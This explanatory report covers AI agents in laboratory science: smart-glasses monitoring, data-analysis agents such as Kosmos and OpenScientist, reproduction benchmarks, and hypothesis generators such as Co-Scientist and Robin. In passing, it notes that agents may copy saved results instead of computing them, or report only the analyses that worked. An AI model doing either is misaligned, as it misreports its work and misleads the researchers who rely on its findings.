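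That is a large improvement, but the test used only about 20 sessions, a tenth of the 200. They came from the same few laboratories as the rest, so the videos are likely to share benches, equipment and habits. An accuracy figure also doesn't show how often the system raises a false alarm. The glasses send clips of 5 to 10 seconds to a server, which examines four frames per second and returns instructions or a warning. With one clip every ten seconds, a false-alarm rate of 5% per clip would interrupt the user about 18 times an hour.

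In trials, LabOS flagged lapses in sterile technique and incubation times that differed from the protocol. It also recorded experts at work and used the recordings to guide beginners. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* reports that junior scientists trained with the system for a week and then raised the level of a protein in cells so well that Cong could not tell their results from those of experts. The preprint puts their efficiency at over 80%. But Cong helped invent the system, and neither account describes a comparison group of beginners who spent the week learning from a colleague, so it is unclear how much the glasses helped. Kourosh Darvish, a University of Toronto scientist who was not involved, called the work promising and said the field needs common standards for validating such systems.

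The experimenter still does most of the handling. A robotic arm can do jobs such as mixing tubes, but Cong and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept. The experimenter also has to judge what the camera cannot show, such as whether a clear liquid is the right one, and decide whether an experiment is still valid after a mistake. LabOS has also helped choose genes to test, but people carried out the experiments.

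Stanford University lists LabOS for licensing as a "Lab Prototype", and NVIDIA reports that the company Rana is introducing it on NVIDIA's smart-glasses platform. Buyers will need the system to keep proper records as well as give good warnings. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, points out that laboratory records must preserve the time, the sample's identity and the instrument's calibration, because software cannot safely reconstruct them afterwards.

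A laboratory can test such a system cheaply before using it with real samples. One person performs the procedure with coloured water and makes ten mistakes from a list written beforehand, such as skipping a step or reaching for the wrong tube. They then repeat the procedure correctly to count false warnings. Ten mistakes are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but they can reveal kinds of mistake the system misses, such as a pipette set to the wrong volume.

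## Analysing data and reproducing published results

When the original data are available, an agent can compute a result instead of reading it off a figure. Its code usually runs, and anyone with the data can rerun it, so an analysis is easier to check than a report. But rerunning an analysis also repeats its mistakes, and the remaining mistakes are mostly wrong choices about what to compute.

### How an agent works through a dataset

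Suppose a biologist uploads blood-test results for 30,000 patients and asks which protein best predicts a disease. The table is too long for the prompt, so the agent first writes a few lines of code to print the column names, some sample rows and the number of blank cells. It uses this output to work out what each column means. It then cleans the data, chooses a statistical method, writes the code and has the harness run it. If the code fails, the error message goes into the prompt and the agent tries again. Once the code works, the agent plots the results, looks for anything odd and revises the analysis. It usually keeps the steps in a notebook, a file that holds both code and its output.

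This loop is good at removing mistakes that stop the program, such as trying to add a name to a number. But code that treats a blank cell as zero runs normally and gives a wrong answer, so nothing prompts the agent to look again.

Agents save a lot of tedious work in cleaning data. According to the medical reference service epocrates, a user gave the biomedical agent Biomni more than 450 files of glucose, diet and activity data, and it combined them and found some patterns in about 40 minutes.

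Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench, keeps a fuller record than a notebook does. According to Anthropic, it saves the code behind each figure, the software environment, a plain-language description and the full message history. The environment matters because the same code can fail or give a different number with another version of a software library. A user can also split a session in two to compare methods. The reviewer agent flags numbers it can't trace and figures that don't match their code. These checks catch inconsistencies, but a consistent analysis can still rest on a bad choice.

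In *Test Driving Claude Science* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher describes trying the workbench on its release day. The task was to find out whether some groups of species move to safer categories on the IUCN Red List, the main register of threatened species, more often than others. The agent presented a plan for approval, then worked for about two hours, mostly waiting for the database. It wrote a few hundred lines of code and compared the earliest and latest assessments of 36,492 species and other taxa.

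In the raw counts, amphibians and mammals seemed to be recovering. The agent warned that this was almost certainly false, because a species can also change category when biologists learn more about it or revise its classification. A hurried analyst might have missed this. But after even a quick look at the code, the researcher found choices they would not have made, and decided to check everything before writing a paper.

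Three other scientists gave similar accounts to Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* (2026). Kelvin Lau liked being able to see each step and the reason for it. Stephen Francis, who studies the genetics of brain tumours, found that the agent's suggestions for the next analysis very often included the three he had in mind, plus a couple he hadn't thought of. Early testers had asked for a "replication" button that makes the agent recheck its output, and Francis said it noticeably improved accuracy. But the agent refused some of his team's questions about herpesviruses for biosecurity reasons. Jerome Lecoq, who used it mainly for literature reviews, found occasional mistakes and thought it was still poor at judging the quality of evidence. Anthropic had given Francis and Lecoq early access, and nobody compared their work with a control group, so these are only impressions.

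### Rerunning, rebuilding and starting from raw data

People use "reproduce" for tasks of very different difficulty. These tasks differ mainly in how much of the analysis someone else has already decided.

| Task | What the agent gets | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun an analysis | The authors' code and data | How to install and run the software |
| Rebuild a result | The paper, without the authors' code | Every detail that the paper omits |
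| Answer an open question | Raw data and a question | The whole analysis |

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can reproduce published results, using papers from computer science, social science and medicine. At the hardest level, the agent installs the software a paper needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The best agents scored around 20% when the benchmark was new. Every task was run three times by people while the benchmark was being built, which showed that all the tasks could be done but didn't provide a human baseline with a time limit.

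By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78% on CORE-Bench Hard when it ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's makers then checked the failures by hand and raised the score to 95%. They had marked several correct answers wrong, some because of tiny rounding differences, and they dropped one task because its dataset was no longer online. The run cost $87, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard.

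The harness made a large difference. The same model scored only 42% in the harness that the benchmark's makers built. But the older Opus 4.1 did better in that harness than in Claude Code, so a low score may reflect a poor match between model and harness.

Reproducing a paper's results in practice is harder than completing these benchmark tasks. The benchmark excludes code that took more than 45 minutes to run and requires only some of each paper's results. Its developers also confirmed that the code worked, which a user with an unfamiliar repository can't assume. If the repository includes saved results, the agent may copy a number instead of computing it unless the user deletes them first.

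Rerunning a paper's code, even perfectly, only confirms that the code produces the published numbers. Rebuilding the result from the paper is a better test of the method, because a second program is unlikely to contain the same bug. OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, tested whether agents could do this for 20 machine-learning papers. Agents had to write all the code themselves, and a model judge scored the results against 8,316 criteria developed with the papers' authors. The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates reached 41.4% after 48 hours, in the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. Those models are now several generations old, so the gap may well have closed or reversed.

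BixBench, from March 2025, tests the third task with about 300 questions on more than 50 biological datasets. The best models at the time answered 17% correctly when they weren't given answer options. YesPress' *Synthetic Sciences wants to hand every researcher an AI co-scientist* (2026), a July profile of a two-person startup, reports that the startup's system scored 92% on a revised version, BixBench Verified. The two scores aren't exactly comparable because the versions differ, but the improvement is probably large. The answers come from experts' analyses, so a high score shows that the agent usually makes the same choices as the expert. Because the benchmark supplies questions with known answers, it can't test whether an agent would have thought to ask them.

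### Kosmos and its 102 statements

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a broad objective and looks for findings by itself. It works in cycles (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks in parallel, some for a data-analysis agent and some for a literature-search agent. It adds summaries of the results to a "world model", a structured store of what the run has found so far, and uses this to choose the next tasks. The store also lets one agent build on another's work without reading its entire history.

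A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average it includes 166 analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, which together produce 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers. The run ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a notebook.

Mitchener and colleagues measured accuracy by asking scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

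| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation of both | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos can check an analysis statement, such as "this protein declines with age", by computing the answer from the data. A literature statement needs a source that supports it. An interpretation has to explain why the protein declines and why that matters, which no calculation can settle. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos gets interpretations wrong because it confuses statistical significance with scientific importance. Their evaluators also noticed that it overstates its claims.

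In one example, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice after cooling had protected their brains from injury. Kosmos and the original researchers calculated the same quantity from the same data, so their close agreement on the size of the change in each of the top 15 substances (R² = 0.998) is not very impressive. Both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making new ones, but the data couldn't support that conclusion because they recorded only the amount of each substance at one moment, not how fast it was being made.

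The 57.9% figure is rough. Even if the 19 statements were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and they are not independent because they come from only three reports. Still, the ordering makes sense. Each discovery in a report rests on about 25 claims, so at these rates about five are wrong, and explanations are more likely to be wrong than measurements. A reader with limited time should therefore check the explanations first.

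Kosmos can also go wrong before it computes anything, as it did when it ignored a column in the Stanford geneticist's 30-million-row dataset. Zhang Jiaxin doesn't describe the first analysis, but ignoring the difference between two kinds of DNA region can hide a finding. If a signal rises by 10% in one kind of region and falls by 10% in the other, and the two are equally common, the average change is zero, so an analysis can miss both changes even if its code is correct.

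Scientists could not step in during a run of the 2025 version, so a misread column could affect 12 hours of work. They can reduce this risk by asking the agent, before it analyses anything, to list every column with its meaning, its number of blanks and whether the analysis will use it. The person who collected the data can read that list in a few minutes.

### OpenScientist

OpenScientist, an open-source system led from Washington University in St. Louis, uses a similar loop. By default, it runs ten rounds of forming hypotheses, running code and searching abstracts, and saves its findings after each round. The March preprint, *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026), describes four main case studies, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Nature Medicine* version appeared on 16 November 2026 and has five, according to Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and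 biomedical discovery* (2026), a summary on a research-tracking site.

In the first case, the agent received data on 325 people and the original grant proposal, and had to find the blood test that best predicts amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. It picked the same marker as a human-led analysis. But Roberts and colleagues ran the case ten times while they improved the prompt and the data, and the earlier runs contained serious errors. The agent read blank cells as zeros, so it counted people without a brain-scan result as free of amyloid. It treated duplicate records as separate people, and took its cutoff for a positive scan from the literature instead of using the study's.

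The published result comes from the final run, after people had found these errors and written instructions to prevent them. It shows what the agent can do under informed supervision, but it is little evidence of how often the agent would succeed unaided. The researchers also checked every script against the reported results and found a complete match. That check would not have caught a blank value treated as zero, because the script would have produced the same wrong number that was reported.

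In the second case, the agent used proteins in the blood of 500 people aged 18 to 99 to predict how long they would survive. The score was the concordance index, the share of pairs of people for whom the model correctly predicts who will die first. Guessing gives 0.5. The agent built its model on half of the people and scored 0.796 on the other half, third among published models tested on that dataset. A model that used only age and sex scored 0.615. That baseline is surprisingly low for such a wide age range, since age usually predicts death well. The deaths may have been concentrated among people of similar age, but a reviewer should check the baseline before attributing the whole improvement to the proteins.

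The journal version reports that the model predicted survival in a hidden evaluation cohort. This is stronger evidence than a result on a data split that the agent makes itself, because an agent can't adjust a model to fit data it never sees.

The third and fourth cases concern tangles in brain cells and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In the fifth, which is new in the journal version, the agent and human analysts separately analysed protein data, following a plan the researchers had set in advance. A blinded comparison found that their results agreed. This avoids the main weakness of the first case, in which people could keep correcting the agent until the result looked right. All five cases test whether the agent's analyses are sound, but Frontier points out that none measures what researchers would find with and without the system.

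### Counting cells when the sample is people

The unit of analysis is what a study has independent examples of. If a researcher measures 1,000 cells from each of eight people, the study has eight independent examples, because cells from one person share that person's genes, age and medical history. A program that treats all 8,000 cells as independent will find tiny differences highly statistically significant.

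OpenScientist's study of tangles compared brain cells with and without tangles from eight donors, using a standard test that did not take the donors into account. The agent mentioned this limitation and checked whether the donors agreed, but it didn't suggest a method that would have fixed it. The agent's final explanation also included a gene, TMEM175, that was only about 1.2% less active (a log difference of −0.018). Roberts and colleagues give this as an example of relying on statistical significance instead of the size of an effect.

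To check for this, a user can compute one number per donor and compare those. Suppose a gene is less active in the tangled cells of five donors and more active in those of the other three. If the gene had no connection with tangles, a split at least that uneven would happen 73% of the time (p = 0.73), however many cells the study includes. Even if all eight donors agreed, p would be 0.008, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold but far larger than the values that come from counting cells. Before the analysis, it also helps to ask the agent what one row represents and how many independent people, animals or samples there are.

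### When the test data leak into the model

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches a model before the test. The score then partly measures memorisation of the answers. Duplicate records are a simple cause. If one copy of a patient's record is in the training set and another is in the test set, the model is tested on an outcome that was in its training data.

Leakage can also happen in steps that don't look like training. An agent might use data from all 500 people to pick the 20 proteins most closely related to survival, and then split the people into training and test halves. The code for the split is correct and the model never trains on the test half, but the agent has already used data from the test half to choose the proteins.

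An agent that works in a loop can also leak information from the test half through its choice of model. Roberts and colleagues asked for the model with the highest score on the test half. An agent could follow that instruction by trying ten models and reporting the best one, whose score would be partly luck. If ten equally good models had scores that varied independently by about 0.03, the best would appear about 0.05 better than it really was. This could fully explain a gain of 0.03, but it is much too little to explain the gain of 0.18 in the survival study, where the proteins also helped in all of 100 random splits.

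The safest precaution is to set aside the test data before giving the agent anything, keeping all of a patient's records on the same side of the split, and to use the test data only once, at the end. If that's no longer possible, the user can shuffle the outcomes among the patients and rerun every step, including the choice of proteins. Shuffling breaks any real connection between the proteins and the outcomes, so the concordance index should be close to 0.5. If it is consistently 0.65, information is leaking.

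### Analyses that nobody counted

An agent can try 50 analyses in the time a person takes to try one, and its report may mention only the few that worked. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one in 20 tests of a nonexistent effect will look significant. If each of the 166 analysis tasks in a Kosmos run tested one such effect, about eight would produce false findings. Roberts and colleagues list OpenScientist's lack of correction for multiple testing across rounds as one of its weaknesses.

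One of the discoveries in the Kosmos paper may include a chance match that came from running many tests. While studying a DNA variant that protects against type 2 diabetes, Kosmos looked for links between five nearby genes and 12 proteins that switch genes on or off. It searched several databases, found one significant match, the protein ATF3 (p = 0.042), and made ATF3 part of its explanation of how the variant works. If that p-value is uncorrected, 12 independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05 even if no real link existed (1 − 0.95¹²), and searching several databases raises the chance of a false match further. Independent data later supported the role of one of the five genes, but that isn't evidence for ATF3.

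A strict correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0003 for 166 tests. One of the other discoveries, a link between the protein SOD2 and scarring of the heart, easily meets this threshold (p = 4 × 10⁻¹³). Another, Kosmos's finding that certain proteins around brain cells start to decline at a particular point in Alzheimer's disease, does not (p = 0.017). The correction is probably too strict, since many of the tasks were exploring the data or checking earlier results, but it separates the findings that need more evidence from those that don't.

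*Spatial Single-Cell Proteomics Reveals Molecular Trajectories Of Tangle-Bearing Neurons In Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026), which appears to continue that Alzheimer's work, tested the idea of such turning points with standard regression. Using a second method helps catch bugs, but it can't rule out a chance result unless it also uses new data.

To find out how many analyses an agent tried, a user should ask it to list every analysis it ran, including those it dropped, and compare the list with the log. A full message history like the one in Claude Science makes this comparison possible. It also helps to have the agent repeat the main analysis with other reasonable choices, such as using a different cutoff or leaving out the most extreme values. A finding that appears under only one set of choices probably isn't real.

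Shuffled data can test the whole process, and Roberts and colleagues used them in their myeloma study. OpenScientist proposed four hypotheses from one dataset, then tested them on a second set of 162 samples and on a copy in which the researchers had randomly reassigned the disease stages. It wasn't told about the shuffling. It found 6,653 genes that differed between stages in the real data and 582 in the shuffled copy, and it noticed that something was wrong with the copy. But after correction for multiple tests, shuffled data should usually contain few such genes or none. Roberts and colleagues concede that some hypotheses kept statistical support even with the real signal removed.

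The agent also rejected its own hypothesis that the biggest change comes between the second and third stages of the disease, because more genes changed between the first and second (615 against 268). The same order appeared in a copy of the data with shuffled labels (112 against 27). Roberts and colleagues treat this as evidence for the finding, but it should count as evidence against it, because shuffled labels contain no information about disease. The order in the shuffled copy must come from something else, such as the sizes of the groups or luck, which could also explain part of the order in the real data. Shuffling the labels 100 times instead of once would show how often the order appears by chance.

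These checks become more important as the number of agents grows. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research that searched data from millions of brain cells. With that many agents, even a strict threshold will let some false leads through, so promising leads need to be tested on data not used in the search. AutoDiscovery, a system from Ai2, found a stronger immune signature than expected in one type of breast cancer, in a dataset researchers had already studied intensively. The team confirmed the finding in a separate group of patients and then in the laboratory.

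## Proposing hypotheses and testing them in the laboratory

Often nobody has collected the new data needed to test a lead, and a researcher then needs a hypothesis, an explanation specific enough for an experiment to contradict it. On 19 May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose hypotheses, Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. People ran the experiments for both. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both teams presented only biological results, and mostly simple hypotheses that a certain drug would work for a certain disease.

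### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Co-Scientist is a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini model but have different instructions. A scientist could ask it to suggest an existing drug that might slow amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The scientist can attach papers and set limits, such as which experiments the laboratory can do.

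A generation agent searches the literature and proposes the first ideas. One of its methods is to write out a debate among imaginary experts until a hypothesis emerges. A reflection agent then criticises each idea. It discards obviously flawed ones after a quick reading, then searches the literature to check whether the rest are plausible and new. A deeper review splits the hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each one separately.

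The search is essential for judging novelty. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, gave the reflection agent ideas that other scientists had already published. The agent scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it.

Next, a ranking agent runs a tournament, comparing ideas in pairs and picking a winner each time. It puts the leading ideas through a debate of several turns and gives weaker ones a single comparison. An evolution agent then writes new ideas by combining the winners, simplifying them or moving away from them. It keeps the old ideas, and the new ones must compete in the tournament too, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

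Finally, a meta-review agent summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' prompts. For example, an ALS drug has to get from the blood into the brain. If only 90% of reviews mention that a candidate can't do this, the summary includes a reminder to check for it in all later reviews. The model itself doesn't change, so everything the system learns during a run is in its prompts and stored notes.

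The cycle repeats until a supervisor agent ends it, and the scientist receives a ranked list. In the leukaemia project described below, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the results.

### What the Elo rating measures

Co-Scientist ranks ideas with the Elo system, which comes from chess. Every new idea starts with a rating of 1,200. If R(A) and R(B) are the ratings of two ideas, A's expected share of wins against B is

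E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and E(A) is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 76%. After a match, the winner gains K × (1 − E) points and the loser drops by the same amount, where E is the winner's expected share and K sets the step size. With K = 32, a common value in chess, a favourite with a 200-point lead gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss.

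The 76% is a forecast of how often the model judge will prefer A to B, not the probability that A is true. It depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to every idea would change none of the forecasts. A rating of 1,500 for an ALS drug therefore can't be compared with 1,500 for a physics idea from another tournament, and the winner of a tournament may still be a bad idea.

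Across 203 research goals, ideas that Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings, and the ratings were still rising at the end. On 15 goals set by biomedical experts, its ideas were eventually rated higher than the experts' own best guesses. Gottweis and colleagues take this as a sign of improving quality. They may be partly right, but the meta-review agent also passes on what won earlier debates, so later ideas may simply be better at winning debates.

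Evidence from outside the tournament is weaker. Experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 of the goals without knowing which system produced which output, and Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But the average across four ranked systems is always 2.5, and if the experts had ranked them at random, Co-Scientist would have done at least this well nearly 40% of the time.

The reflection agent's correctness scores were also only a rough guide on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. It would score a right answer above a wrong one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These tests used Gemini 2.0 models, which Google has since replaced, so current models may well review better.

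### Drugs for leukaemia and liver scarring

When Google announced Co-Scientist in 2025, it reported drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The pathologist Favia Dubyk dismissed those results as too vague for any legitimate scientist to take seriously, according to Futurism. The *Nature* paper describes the results in more detail.

Gottweis and colleagues first had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs. Oncologists chose five from its 30 highest-ranked candidates, and three of the five slowed or killed leukaemia cells in culture. Some evidence already supported all three. One of them, binimetinib, had been tested in leukaemia patients in a clinical trial, with limited success, though Co-Scientist suggested using it earlier in treatment.

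The team then asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts picked three from the list, and one of them, an experimental compound called KIRA6, worked. The table gives the concentration that halved the measured response in each type of cell, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
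| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, which suggests that some dose could harm the cancer and spare other cells. But a dose high enough to affect HL-60 or MOLM-13 cells would harm the TK6 cells first. KIRA6 might therefore suit one subtype of the disease. Researchers had already studied its target, the protein IRE1α, in this leukaemia, so only the choice of compound was new.

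Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In MOLM-13 cells, the drugs in most of these combinations worked better together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, some of the drugs interfered with each other.

The leukaemia experiments did not include a comparable set of drugs chosen by oncologists without the system, so nobody knows whether three out of five, or one out of three, is better than a specialist would do. A study of liver fibrosis (scarring) did include such a comparison. Gary Peltz of Stanford chose two drugs from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist suggested three. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), neither of Peltz's drugs helped in human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's, including the approved cancer drug vorinostat, blocked scarring and promoted regeneration.

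That is encouraging, but five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five were going to work regardless of who chose them, both would end up on the list of three by chance 30% of the time. Thakur (2026) adds in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* that these miniature livers reproduce only some features of a real liver.

### Robin's cycle

A Co-Scientist run ends with a list, while Robin works in a cycle that continues after the first experiment. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle. Robin coordinates three agents: Crow surveys the literature, Falcon evaluates candidates in more depth, and Finch analyses data. FutureHouse applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

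Crow read about the disease, and Robin proposed treating it by helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis. Falcon evaluated molecules that might do this, and people tested ten of them in the laboratory. Finch analysed the measurements and found that one, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis.

To help explain the effect of Y-27632, Robin then proposed measuring which genes became more or less active in treated cells. People did the experiment, and Finch found higher activity in ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells. Thakur rightly calls this a clue to the mechanism rather than proof, because a gene can become more active as a side effect. Robin also used the first round of drug results to propose more candidates. The best was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. It blocks the same enzymes as Y-27632, so the second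 round improved on the first hit using the same approach. A later candidate, KL001, differed more because it acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

FutureHouse describes the intellectual framework as entirely AI-driven, reporting that Robin generated every hypothesis, chose the experiments, analysed the data and produced the main figures in the paper. People still chose the disease and did all the bench work, and Nature Asia reports that both teams say a scientist would always be involved.

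Critics called the ripasudil idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team says that, as far as it knows, nobody had proposed this class of drug for the disease. It also concedes that the idea was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously surprising move by a Go-playing program. The more important limit is that the evidence comes from experiments on cells, which show that ripasudil helps cells take up debris. Nobody has shown that it protects sight.

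### A hypothesis that the laboratory had already tested

The best-known test of Co-Scientist used a question whose answer the scientists already knew. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head that holds DNA and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria and injects the DNA. Some bacteria carry pieces of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can build their own heads but not tails. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had reached very different species of bacteria, even though a tail can normally attach to only a few species.

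Their experiments, then unpublished, showed that bursting cells release heads without tails, and that the heads pick up loose tails from various phages. The tail then determines which species the DNA can enter.

Costa had first tried Co-Scientist on another problem, how bacteria begin to pass DNA directly to each other. It returned five hypotheses that would have taken months to test, so Penadés suggested giving it the solved question instead. After two days it again returned five hypotheses, the first of which was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that some of the other four opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

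The dispute is about how much of the answer was already public. Two years earlier, Penadés's own group had reported that cf-PICIs make their own heads and take only the tails from phages, in *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023). Biologists also knew that tails determine the host, so it was a short step to infer that cf-PICIs can enter several kinds of bacteria if their heads can use tails from several kinds of phage.

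A hypothesis that is only a short step from existing knowledge can still be hard to find. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés explains that the group had assumed for years that cells release complete particles, with heads and tails together. According to the blog post *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, seven other AI systems given the same background also missed the idea, although they ran for minutes and Co-Scientist ran for days.

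Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that Co-Scientist received the research question, an introduction and a reference list. People who knew the answer had selected the facts in this material, so it could have helped Co-Scientist even if every fact was public. A fairer test would have someone who doesn't know the answer prepare the material.

Co-Scientist also contributed less than the headline result suggests. Penadés says it gave the final picture without explaining how the heads and tails meet, and that its output lacked many of the new concepts in the group's paper. It did suggest examining the two proteins that join a head to a tail, which was the right place to look. This was a good inference from well-chosen facts, but the group spent its years on experiments as well as on the idea, and Co-Scientist did none of the experiments. One success also doesn't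 show how often the system is right.

### Can AI tell good ideas from bad ones?

A tournament is useful only if its judge can recognise a good idea, and the evidence on that is poor. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas written by 49 language technology researchers with ideas on the same topics from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin, and 79 researchers reviewed them. The AI ideas scored higher for novelty (5.64 out of 10 against 4.84) and slightly lower for feasibility.

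The human ideas were not the best people can do. Most of the writers came up with theirs on the spot and, on average, ranked them only in the top 43% of their own ideas.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers either an AI or a human idea to carry out, without saying which. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell much more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and the human ideas now scored higher on many of them. Running an experiment can show that a simpler method works just as well, which reviewers can't learn from reading the proposal.

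These results cover one field and a 2024 model, so they don't establish that current AI ideas are worse than human ones. But they show that reviewers can misjudge which ideas are promising, and using models as judges doesn't solve this problem. In the first study, human reviewers agreed with one another about strong and weak ideas only 56% of the time, and the best model judge agreed with them 53% of the time.

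Newer models have not clearly improved. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. In a November 2026 rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The below-chance score could be bad luck, or the model may consistently favour something that experts dislike. Either way, models' progress in mathematics and coding hasn't given them reliable research taste.

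Repeating the comparisons has limited benefit because the same model tends to make the same mistake about the same pair. If a judge were right 60% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority of 15 verdicts would be right 79% of the time. But more matches in an Elo tournament will not correct a preference that persists across verdicts, such as one for ideas that sound ambitious.

The experts' labels are opinions, and experts may prefer another idea to an unusual one that turns out to be right. *TASTE* therefore measures agreement with current experts, not the ability to predict discoveries.

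### Many ideas, little variety

Si and colleagues also found that their agent repeated itself. Of the 4,000 ideas they generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. After a while, extra ideas had almost no value, even though they cost very little to generate.

There is some evidence of narrowing across science as a whole. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that research using AI covered a range of topics about 5% smaller than research that did not. Most of the research using AI relied on older tools that need large datasets, which draws people to subjects where data are plentiful, so the finding is weak evidence about chatbots. Chatbots could narrow science in a different way, by giving thousands of researchers the same suggestions.

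The usual reply is that repetition comes from how people use the models. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) asked GPT-4 for new product ideas for students. When the prompt told it to list short ideas first and then make them bolder and more different, the results were almost as varied as those from groups of people. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), asks a model for several answers instead of one, with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

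Both methods take little effort and are worth trying, but products and stories are easier to vary than hypotheses, which also have to fit the evidence. Google DeepMind describes the same tension in Co-Scientist, where a more cautious agent tends towards safe, known ideas and a more original one is more likely to go wrong. To keep some variety, Co-Scientist groups similar ideas and has its evolution agent move away from existing ones. The tournament tends to reduce that variety because a single judge's preferences decide which ideas survive.

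An AI suggestion can still broaden a laboratory's thinking. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Dewpoint Therapeutics was looking for ways to dissolve certain protein droplets inside cells. Co-Scientist suggested gluing them together instead, which might stop the cell from reading the cancer gene MYC. The researchers found the concept attractive, but only an experiment can show whether it works.

### From a plan to the bench

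Testing an idea in the laboratory requires a protocol, the exact list of materials and steps. In July 2026, researchers asked Biomni, the biomedical agent from the startup Phylo, to plan a gene-editing experiment that would insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Biomni determined the sequence, designed the assembly of the fragments, planned how to grow the bacteria and specified a test for whether the insertion had worked. Phylo's co-founder Yuanhao Qu said it had completed the whole process apart from the bench work.

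Ross King, who led the work on the robot Adam, objects that such protocols look complete but are often unreliable. Zhang Jiaxin reports that King compares them to a soufflé recipe, because an inexperienced cook who follows one is unlikely to make a perfect soufflé. A written step may leave out how the mixture should look, or what to do if it looks wrong.

Small gaps in a protocol add up. If each of 12 steps independently has a 95% chance of working as written, the whole protocol works only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). The Biomni test was also favourable because inserting DNA into a plasmid is a routine job with many published examples, and software can check much of the design before lab work begins. A new technique would have neither advantage. Smart glasses that monitor bench work may catch some mistakes, but someone still has to work out why a correctly performed step failed.

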